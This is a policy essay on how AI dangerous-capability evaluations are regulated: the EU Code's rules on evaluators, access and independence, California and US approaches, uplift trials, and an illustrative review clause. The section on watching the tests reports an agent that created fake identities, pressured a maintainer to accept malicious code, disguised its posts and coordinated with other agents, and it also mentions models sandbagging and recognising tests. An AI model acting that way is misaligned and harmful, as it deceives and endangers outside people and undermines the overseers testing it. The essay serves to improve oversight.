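Signatories promise that the main evaluations will be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The glossary gives sensible but optional examples of how to demonstrate each. For internal validity, these include using large enough samples, inspecting transcripts in detail, and either blinding or reporting how closely human graders agreed.

Reproducibility may push developers towards automated tests. The glossary defines it as getting consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions, which is easier with quiz questions than with expert red-teaming or an uplift trial. The definition needn't rule out those two methods, since another tester can replay a red-teamer's successful prompts and another team can reanalyse a trial's data. But a cautious compliance department may well prefer automated tests because it wouldn't have to argue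 that they meet the definition.

Developers report the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. They have to explain how they ran and scored each evaluation, how they got the model's best performance and, "where applicable", how the scores compare with human baselines. The Code sets no minimum number of people for a baseline and doesn't specify which people to test, so five experts could be enough.

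The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples that show no problems rule out very little, but the developer must also supply any transcript that materially affected its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a much larger random sample. The five-sample minimum applies only to the report and doesn't limit how many transcripts the developer's own staff should read.

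### Evaluators' qualifications, time and access

The Code is more definite about the teams that conduct evaluations, who are the people a signatory most clearly needs. These teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger being assessed. The Code suggests three ways to show expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a respected evaluation method; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. A virologist with a doctorate could meet this standard without knowing how to randomise participants or calculate a sample size. Developers who run uplift trials should recruit someone with these skills, although the list doesn't mention them.

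Teams also need enough access to the model. Depending on the test, this can include its written reasoning, measurements from inside it, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should receive relevant information about the model's training and earlier results, and enough computing power to repeat their tests.

The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods, including the time to design and debug a test and analyze its results. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release. That is half the example period, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke the Code, because the figure isn't binding and METR wasn't necessarily the only outside evaluator. Even 20 days is usually too short for an uplift trial, because running the trial can take longer than that, as with Active Site's laboratory trial,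 which ran for eight weeks.

Signatories also commit to eliciting at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in their scenarios could. This could require far more work than the 20-day example suggests. In its rules on protecting model weights, the Code describes one group of attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. If such a group spent three months trying to misuse a model, it would put in around 600 person-days. Five evaluators working for 20 business days would put in 100. The evaluators have some advantages, such as a model that doesn't refuse requests, but it's hard to be confident that these make up for a sixfold difference in effort.

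### External evaluators and the two exceptions

Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The evaluators must know the relevant field, be experienced in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer can't store or analyse their prompts or the model's replies without the evaluators' permission. This matters for hacking tests, because a developer that could read the prompts might train the model to do well on the tests.

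A signatory can skip outside testing in two situations. One is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that counts as safe. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different route to harm, and the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known difference between the models that could materially raise the risk.

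This exception lets automated tests help decide whether any outsider examines the model. That's reasonable for a small, weak model, but less so if the benchmarks are saturated. The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and allow for measurement error, so a developer that relied on a saturated benchmark would arguably be in breach, though the AI Office would have to notice the problem.

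The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and can't appoint any. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code doesn't specify how much uncertainty to add. The developer must justify either exception in its Model Report.

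After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model meets the "similarly safe" test. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible conduct, and they can't block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the danger. If terms like these had covered METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic could not have held the general power to veto them.

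### Who counts as independent

The Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and to be free to reach their own conclusions. Good evaluations are expensive, and an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to keep that developer happy. Evaluators who work unpaid, as METR did for Mythos 5.1, avoid this problem but need another source of funds.

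The AI Office is working on a scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, participants suggested clarifications and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says its current views may change. A score would be more useful than a pass or fail because it could show the difference between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a developer and one that gets 80%.

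### What changed between the drafts

The second draft of the Code attached key performance indicators, including numerical targets, to its measures. The safety chapter of the final Code has no such indicators. It still contains a few numbers, such as the five samples and the 30-day limit on blocking publication, but some of the others, like the 20 business days, are only examples. Elsewhere, signatories promise "adequate" staffing and "appropriate" methods.

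Dropping targets was defensible. If the Code had required 100 hours of expert probing for every model, that would have been excessive for a model that can barely write a working program and far too little for one that finds new security flaws, and some developers would have stopped once they reached 100 hours. Without a minimum, though, a regulator who thinks a developer did too little has to argue about what "adequate" means with a company that knows its own model much better than the regulator does.

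The commitment on external review also became narrower. The third draft would have required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, unless the model was safe enough to be exempt. The final version requires only the evaluations. In the Code, an evaluation is one technique for studying a risk, while an assessment also covers identifying the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable. An outside firm can now fulfil the commitment by running tests and reporting the scores, without giving an opinion on the developer's conclusion. METR's criticisms of Anthropic's staff survey came from checking the developer's reasoning, which the final Code doesn't require anyone outside the company to do before release.

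### The dispute over mandatory external assessment

CCIA Europe, a trade group for technology companies, had criticised the external risk assessments in the third draft as burdensome. The legal argument against them starts from recital 114 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage under which developers can carry out adversarial testing through "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. According to this argument, a code for showing compliance with the Act shouldn't remove that choice.

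Supporters can reply that "as appropriate" can also require external testing, which may be the only appropriate kind for the most dangerous models. The Code is also voluntary, so a developer that prefers to test alone can try to prove compliance another way. The European Commission now calls external evaluators a key element of assessing systemic risk, citing Article 55(1)(b). That provision is weak support, since it requires developers to assess and reduce risks but doesn't mention outsiders.

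The practical arguments matter more. Each outsider with access to an unprotected model could leak it or have a laptop stolen. Few people know enough about both pathogens and language models to do the work, so developers could have to delay launches while they wait for the same small group of evaluators. This would be hardest on smaller companies. The Code addresses some of these problems by requiring evaluators to have security procedures, allowing background checks, and letting small developers ask the AI Office for support.

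Developers are judging products they want to sell. A regulator with an evaluation unit of 36 people can't examine every important model closely, so without outside evaluators it would depend almost entirely on what developers chose to report. Political support for compulsory testing has also grown. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for it in September 2026.

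The case for outside testing seems stronger, at least for the few models near the frontier. Leaks are a danger, but developers already manage that risk with thousands of their own employees and contractors. The shortage of evaluators is partly due to weak demand, and a firm requirement would give more people a reason to enter the field. Exempting developers who can't find an evaluator is understandable for now, but it means they lose little if the shortage continues.

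Even so, outside testing can happen without human review. An external firm can run automated tests, have an AI model grade the answers and send in the scores. This could be common, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects automated tests to be among the first that new outside evaluators run.

### What the Code leaves open

Suppose Larkfield signs the Code. Its qualified engineers choose the automated tests, another AI model looks for anything unexpected in the new one, and a third grades the answers. An outside firm runs more automated tests. Larkfield skips human red-teaming and uplift trials, arguing that its methods are state-of-the-art. The AI Office might reject that argument, but the Code doesn't settle whether it should. The Code requires people to form the evaluation teams and make the decision, but leaves open whether people do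 almost any of the work in between.

If the outside firm concludes that the model has crossed a risk tier and Larkfield's own team thinks it hasn't, the Code also doesn't say how to settle the disagreement or require another test. Larkfield would have to include the firm's report in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, so the AI Office could at least see the dispute. The firm would also keep control over publishing its findings. The AI Office might not see a dispute among Larkfield's own staff, because the Code doesn't require developers to record dissenting opinions, though it treats staff being able to challenge decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture.

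The Code does not specify how much weight reviewers' findings should carry. A signatory must explain whether and how external evaluators influenced its decision, but it could meet this requirement by stating that it read their report and disagreed. The margin of safety must account for the possibility that testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. Accounting for past accuracy is a good idea, but few developers could do it today because hardly anyone has tracked whether past verdicts were right.

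The Code is clearer about who is responsible inside the company. In one arrangement it recommends, the heads of research or product manage the risks, while another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do it. That executive can't also run research or products, and a board committee oversees them all. This separates the person checking the risk from the people who want the launch, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends. But the Code doesn't give the risk officer a veto, so a head of product could still release a model over the officer's objections if the company's rules allow it.

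### California and the federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and test thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can publish this in a system card, so a company that already writes detailed system cards has little extra to do.

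A developer could report that no outsiders took part and still comply, if this was true and consistent with its framework. The law doesn't set qualifications for evaluators, require any particular test or mention uplift trials. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 is better than the EU Code in that it explicitly covers the danger from models that a developer uses internally. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that danger. Preparing them needn't involve human testers, but it does make someone at the company consider the danger before release.

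A June 2026 federal executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, or about 21 business days, which is close to the Code's example. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) doubts that the arrangement is really voluntary, since the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government specialists probe the models themselves or mainly run automated tests, or what happens when those specialists disagree with a developer.

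### Guidance from the international network

The most practical advice on human checking is in non-binding guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It does not cover expert assessments of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level, or tests of models that act as agents. For uplift studies, it refers readers to RAND's guidance.

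Within those limits, it is more specific than the EU Code. The Network considers it one of the most important changes in procedure, when people stop grading every answer, to check the AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators should keep the AI grader's logs as well as the tested model's, so that someone can trace a strange score to the model or the grader. They should also document each change they try in order to improve a model's performance, including the changes they abandon.

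The Network's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, with evaluators settling their methods and drafting the report before they start testing the model. The EU Code requires developers to define their risk tiers in advance but doesn't ask them to preregister individual tests.

For cheaper checks, the guidance cites a starter kit from Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. The kit is for testing applications built on language models, such as a company's customer-service chatbot, not for assessing dangerous capabilities. But one of the practices the Network cites it for would work just as well in those assessments: running a small trial, with automated checks or a person looking at some of the answers, before paying for the full test. The Network doesn't say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize.

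## How a code could specify the human role

Research on similar rules suggests that trying to close these gaps by adding "A qualified person shall review every assessment" to the EU Code could do more harm than good.

In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found evidence that they often can't. Requiring oversight then makes a faulty system look safe and gives the agency and its supplier a way to avoid responsibility. A year later, the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price described a related trap, in which lawmakers notice something a machine does badly and assign a person to do it without asking whether the two will work well together.

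The same thing could happen in a dangerous-capability assessment. Suppose Larkfield gives a retired virologist a 300-page file on Thursday and asks for a signature on Friday. Larkfield can then truthfully announce that an independent expert reviewed the model, which would be good marketing, but nobody would know any more about the model. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology that AI evaluations already serve as both marketing and governance tools, and that the companies selling AI help to design them.

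Green's argument may apply less to assessors, because it concerns people who oversee an algorithm's decisions in use. An assessor can have weeks to work, rerun a test and look for evidence that nobody has yet. The experts who marked down the plans written with Mythos 5.2, for example, found a weakness that a quiz would probably have missed. But these differences apply more to people who probe, grade or take part in trials than to an executive who signs the final file, whose position is much closer to that of the overseers Green described.

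Green would require agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of human oversight works before they rely on it. A code could do the same by specifying the reviewer's task and having the developer show that the reviewer can do it, for example by testing whether the reviewer catches dangerous transcripts planted in the sample.

### Which job, and what triggers it

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) suggests that outside assessments can build confidence in a developer's safety claims, make the methods more independent and supply missing expertise. These purposes require different people with different access. Someone who checks a claim needs the developer's data, while a hacker who supplies expertise may need little more than the model. If a code requires only "external review", the developer can choose the cheapest kind.

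*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates producing evidence from analysing it, and suggests that the two probably take very different skills. It argues that there is little benefit in having the specialists who try to break into a company's systems work for the same organisation that judges the company's overall risk. It also predicts that outsiders will produce only a small share of the relevant facts and the company will report the rest. The EU Code requires outside testers but not an outside analyst. If this is right, a code should call for both, as separate appointments, and the analyst should read everything and be able to ask the company how it got its numbers.

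The next choice is when people have to be involved. In its first year, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on models likely to match or surpass the best available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the depth of the review to how far the new model has advanced. Both approaches are slightly circular, because the developer has to know roughly how capable a model is before deciding how thoroughly to test it. A cheap automated test can solve this problem if the threshold for triggering a review is low. But it can't be the only trigger, because experts are involved partly to find what the tests miss.

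A review triggered by release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator, but it is right about when the incident arose. A code should therefore also require a review before a developer begins using a powerful model widely within the company. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) go further and argue that evaluation of AI systems should be continuous and have a basis in law, because short tests reveal little about real-world performance.

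### The question the reviewer answers

Two reviewers can agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether it is dangerous, so "Is this model dangerous?" is a bad question to ask them. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions from the meetings where graduate students critique scientific papers: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? A reviewer who asked these questions would not treat a high score on a virology quiz as proof that the model helps with laboratory work.

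*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 reporting standard, goes further by asking developers to say which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. It also asks them to predict how models will perform in the near future. The standard's 23 advisers came from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test, though readers would probably notice the test's flaws in a report that detailed.

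A code could turn these items into a question for the reviewer: "Could three biology graduates with a rented laboratory complete this step within six months with the model's help, and what result would change your mind?" If the reviewer can't think of any such result, the developer has reason to doubt that the reviewer's answer depends on evidence.

### Qualifications and independence

IAPS's *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, written to advise the American standards agency, recommended that outside evaluators have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. A code that guarantees only some of these could easily make human review the formality that Green warned about. For example, a skilled hacker without access to the unfiltered model will mostly test how well it refuses requests rather than what it can do.

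Independence should also cover who writes the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, discusses the conflict of interest when companies assess their own models, and notes that the line between developing an evaluation and conducting it can blur. If an outside firm runs Larkfield's test with Larkfield's grader, it mainly confirms that Larkfield calculated its results correctly. Someone other than the company being assessed should write at least some of the tests.

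An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have government agencies set hazard levels for AI and place independent examiners inside developers. It is modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. Like Apollo's evaluators, these examiners would see decisions while staff were still making them. But an examiner who works with the same engineers for three years may start to think like them. Rotating examiners between companies would help, but it would also make it easier for one company's secrets to reach another. Paying examiners from a common fund would address their financial dependence on developers without adding that risk.

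### Access and time

The EU Code promises evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
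| AL2 | Some measurements from inside the model and substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

Even AL1, the lowest level, lets an evaluator use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and read its written reasoning, which is most of what someone probing the model needs. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third party AI research* notes that many companies block some of the requests researchers would want to make, so an ordinary customer's account would be much worse for this work.

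AL1 access is least useful for testing a model that underperforms on purpose. In the AISI sandbagging contest, a little further training restored such models' full performance, but Charnock and colleagues class training as full, or "white-box", access. A code that granted only AL1 would therefore deny outsiders the method that has worked best. Apollo Research (2026) also wants evaluators to have white-box access, because models increasingly recognise tests. A drafter could allow outsiders to train the model at every access level and reserve the other internal tools for AL3.

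Developers have good reasons to hesitate, because an evaluator with the unfiltered model could misuse it, and even the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words can reveal its size and design. Other industries already use many of the solutions, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where people can read documents but not take them away. Evaluators can also train the model through an interface that doesn't give them the weights. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which drew on 39 experts, maps types of access against their risks, and a code could refer to such a map instead of creating its own.

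Charnock and colleagues found that the time evaluators get ranges from no access before release to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger. It also makes them less likely to report one that isn't there, which gives developers a selfish reason to allow more time.

STREAM asks developers to report separately how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release. A code should set a minimum for this too. Otherwise a company could give an evaluator 20 days, receive the report on the last day and release the model the next morning.

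### Whether anybody acts on the findings

A good review is wasted if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific, proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Governments had taken up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

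The 86% of problems counted as getting no response may include some that companies fixed quietly, or fixed without crediting the people who found them. Outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix. A code could deal with this simply by requiring the developer to answer every significant finding in writing by a set date, even if only to say that it disagrees.

The power to delay a release is more contentious. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluation regimes let companies carry on until a third party shows that a model is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it's safe. The objection is serious because AISI itself says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. But no developer could use today's methods to prove that a very capable model is safe, so strictly requiring proof would amount to banning such models. Some people would welcome a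 ban, but they should argue for it openly and not through a testing code.

A code could take a middle course and put the burden of proof on the developer only where there is a specific warning. An expert's objection would then delay the model for further testing, but not block it permanently. If five reviewers each wrongly object to one safe model in ten, independently of one another, 41% of safe models will draw at least one objection. That rate is tolerable if an objection delays a release by a few weeks, but not if it prevents the release altogether. Companies can evidently slow down when they see a reason. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after the recent incidents.

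A requirement to record dissent would be the easiest item on the list to add. STREAM already calls for developers to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean, and the EU Code could adopt this. If a lone dissenter turns out to have been right, that reviewer is worth hiring again, but nobody would know who it was without a record.

### A trial that costs $1.9 million

Active Site's laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models launched while it ran. If each model had needed its own trial of the same size and price, those four trials would have cost $7.6 million in one summer and required 612 novices.

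One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, thinks finding staff is a harder problem than money. LAB-Bench, an automated biology test, cost $2.9 million, and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million. Developers can rerun an automated test on each new model, but models tend to overtake the experts within months. The trial took four people more than a year, and the co-author especially wants more people who are good at running operations.

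The proposal is to keep testing every model with fast automated tests and to run a large trial about twice a year to check what the test scores mean. If a trial found that models scoring 60% on a quiz gave little uplift, developers would have some reason to worry less about the next model that scores 55%. This seems better than either method alone, but two trials a year would yield only four comparisons in two years, which isn't many for working out how quiz scores relate to uplift. The method also needs a quiz that models haven't already saturated.

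Testing several models in one trial would reduce the number of participants needed. Detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15% takes 138 people per group, so three separate trials would need 828. One trial with three models and a shared comparison group would need 552, before any correction for making three comparisons. The co-author says adding a model is straightforward because most of the costs are fixed. That is true if everyone uses all the models, as in Active Site's trial, but such a trial can't show which model raised the success rate.

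The co-author adds the condition that release decisions must be reversible, at least to a meaningful degree. The wait for a trial's results could be longer than the "few months" of higher risk that may be tolerable, according to the post. If trials started every January and July, ran for two months and took another month to analyse, a model released the day after one started would wait six months for the next trial and three more for the result. The co-author also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear. But if 20 people started each week, it would take 14 weeks to enrol 276, and the last of them would need another eight weeks to finish.

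A code should also define "reversible" carefully, because withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already learned from it. This may matter less in hacking, where a defender can often fix the flaw, than in biology, where a working protocol for a pathogen would stay dangerous indefinitely. A code should therefore allow release before a trial only when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, has stronger safeguards ready to switch on, and has other evidence that serious misuse is unlikely in the meantime. For a model with public weights, the trial would have to come first.

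### Watching the tests themselves

Dangerous-capability tests can cause harm too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two practice networks in July, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. AISI gave the models internet access so they could download tools, and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off to see what a capable attacker could do.

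In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

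The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI couldn't tell for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe there was no legitimate solution, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert did not come until the morning of 28 July. Staff at AISI then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI's general security monitoring had raised the alert only because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no monitoring on the evaluation itself, so an agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer.

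OpenAI describes a second case at Irregular, a security company that tests its models, where a set-up mistake connected supposedly isolated tests to the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some models then took offensive actions in the real world. Because Irregular had granted internet access by accident, whereas AISI had done so deliberately, a rule that only required permission for internet access would have missed one of the two cases.

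AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its work. The monitoring is meant to flag or block an agent's actions. Monitoring is the right place to start, because no person can follow 122 runs at once. The supervisor then responds to the alarms, and needs the authority to stop a run without first asking the people who want the result.

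The incident should also make drafters cautious about requiring realistic tests. Testing a model without internet access may understate what an attacker could get from it, but open access puts people outside the test at risk. AISI admits that it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. A code could require evaluators to justify internet access for each new model.

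### A clause to try out

The following clause is invented, and the numbers in it are guesses.

For example, a code could require developers to set an alert score and a higher danger score for each listed danger before testing. If a model reached the alert score, or a tester recorded a way to make it do something that could lead to severe harm, the developer would have to appoint three specialists from the regulator's list. They would have 20 working days with the least restricted version of the model, including the means to train it further. Before seeing the others' answers, each specialist would have to state in writing whether the model could cause the harm in the threat scenario, alone or by helping people, and what result would change that answer. If any specialist answered yes, or the model reached the danger score, the developer would have to apply the stronger safeguards before release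 or wider internal use. It could remove them only after a test chosen by the specialists had shown them to be unnecessary, or 30 working days after its board had sent the regulator its reasons and every specialist's answer. Whenever a model under test could act on a computer, a monitor would have to watch the run as it happened, and a named person would have to have the power to stop it.

Suppose first that experts find a danger the tests missed. Larkfield sets an alert score of 20 out of 40 on its hacking tasks and a danger score of 32, and its new model scores 14. But a prober discovers that the model is very good at impersonating a pump supplier and can talk a water company's staff into switching off their own protections, which none of the tasks measure. The review happens only because the clause lets the prober's record trigger it even when the score is below the alert level.

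One of the three specialists answers yes, which is enough under the clause to require the safeguards, although a majority vote would have released the model without them. This seems right, because the prober has already got the model to do it. But Barnett and Thiergart caution that it's less clear how far a skill shown in one setting carries over to another, and this is the concern of the two who answered no. So the specialists propose a test in which 60 volunteers at a real water company receive the model's messages mixed in with genuine ones. If 18 follow the instructions, the doubters were wrong. If none do, Larkfield has a good case for lifting the safeguards.

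Now suppose that another model scores 36 out of 40, which is above the danger score, but all three specialists answer no. They argue that the practice networks have no defenders and that the model makes enough noise to alert any security team. They may well be right, but experts can misjudge what a score implies, as the forecasts for Active Site's trial showed. These three also probably had similar teachers, so they could all be making the same mistake.

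The clause requires the specialists to turn their opinion into a prediction. They choose to run the model 50 times against a defended copy of the network, and predict no more than two successes. If the model succeeds 12 times, the safeguards stay. If it never succeeds, its true success rate on that network is probably below about 6%, which supports the specialists' opinion but doesn't quite prove it. Larkfield can still release the model with the stronger safeguards before the runs are over, though it loses some customers by doing so.

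The clause works less well in biology. A laboratory test that could settle such a dispute might take months, and the model would refuse legitimate scientists' questions throughout. Larkfield's board could use its power to lift the safeguards after 30 working days. If a board did so every time, the clause would become a formality, so the regulator should publish how often each company uses this power.

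### Rigidity, small firms and scarce experts

The best objection to any such clause is that nobody yet knows enough to write it. Cotra calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims an auditor could check. Methods also go out of date. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, and a code that had required that method would now steer evaluators away from testing models as agents. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it doesn't want to mandate requirements and hopes instead to develop voluntary practices that could later inform formal standards.

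These are good reasons not to write methods into a code. IAPS recommended that guidelines specify outcomes and leave the techniques open. The illustrative clause mostly does this, since it doesn't say how the specialists should test the model. The clause's numbers could expire after a year unless the regulator renewed them. Cotra's worry arguably counts in favour of the written answers, because she complains that standards can't develop while everyone relies on opaque judgement. Keeping a record of experts' predictions and what happened next would begin to build the missing science.

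The burden on small firms is easier to deal with. Most of them build models that would never reach the alert score, so the clause would cost them little more than the automated tests. A small firm whose model does reach it should not get an exemption, because the danger doesn't depend on the developer's size. The review takes 60 specialist days, or $90,000 at an assumed $1,500 a day. That would hurt a small company but is less than a twentieth of the cost of Active Site's trial. The large trials are the main burden, and METR's post suggests that developers could pool the money for them or that government institutes could run them. Charnock and colleagues add that standard terms would save everyone from negotiating each evaluation from scratch.

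The shortage of experts is a much smaller problem for reviews than it sounds. In the summer of 2025, frontier models were arriving at a rate of about 26 a year. If every one of them triggered a review for a given danger, the reviews would take 1,560 specialist days a year, or about seven people working full time. Finding seven virologists with the right skills and security clearance would still take some work. The shortage is worse for trials, because each needs a dedicated team for months and there are hardly any such teams. A regulator with money to spend on the shortage should probably spend most of it on trials.
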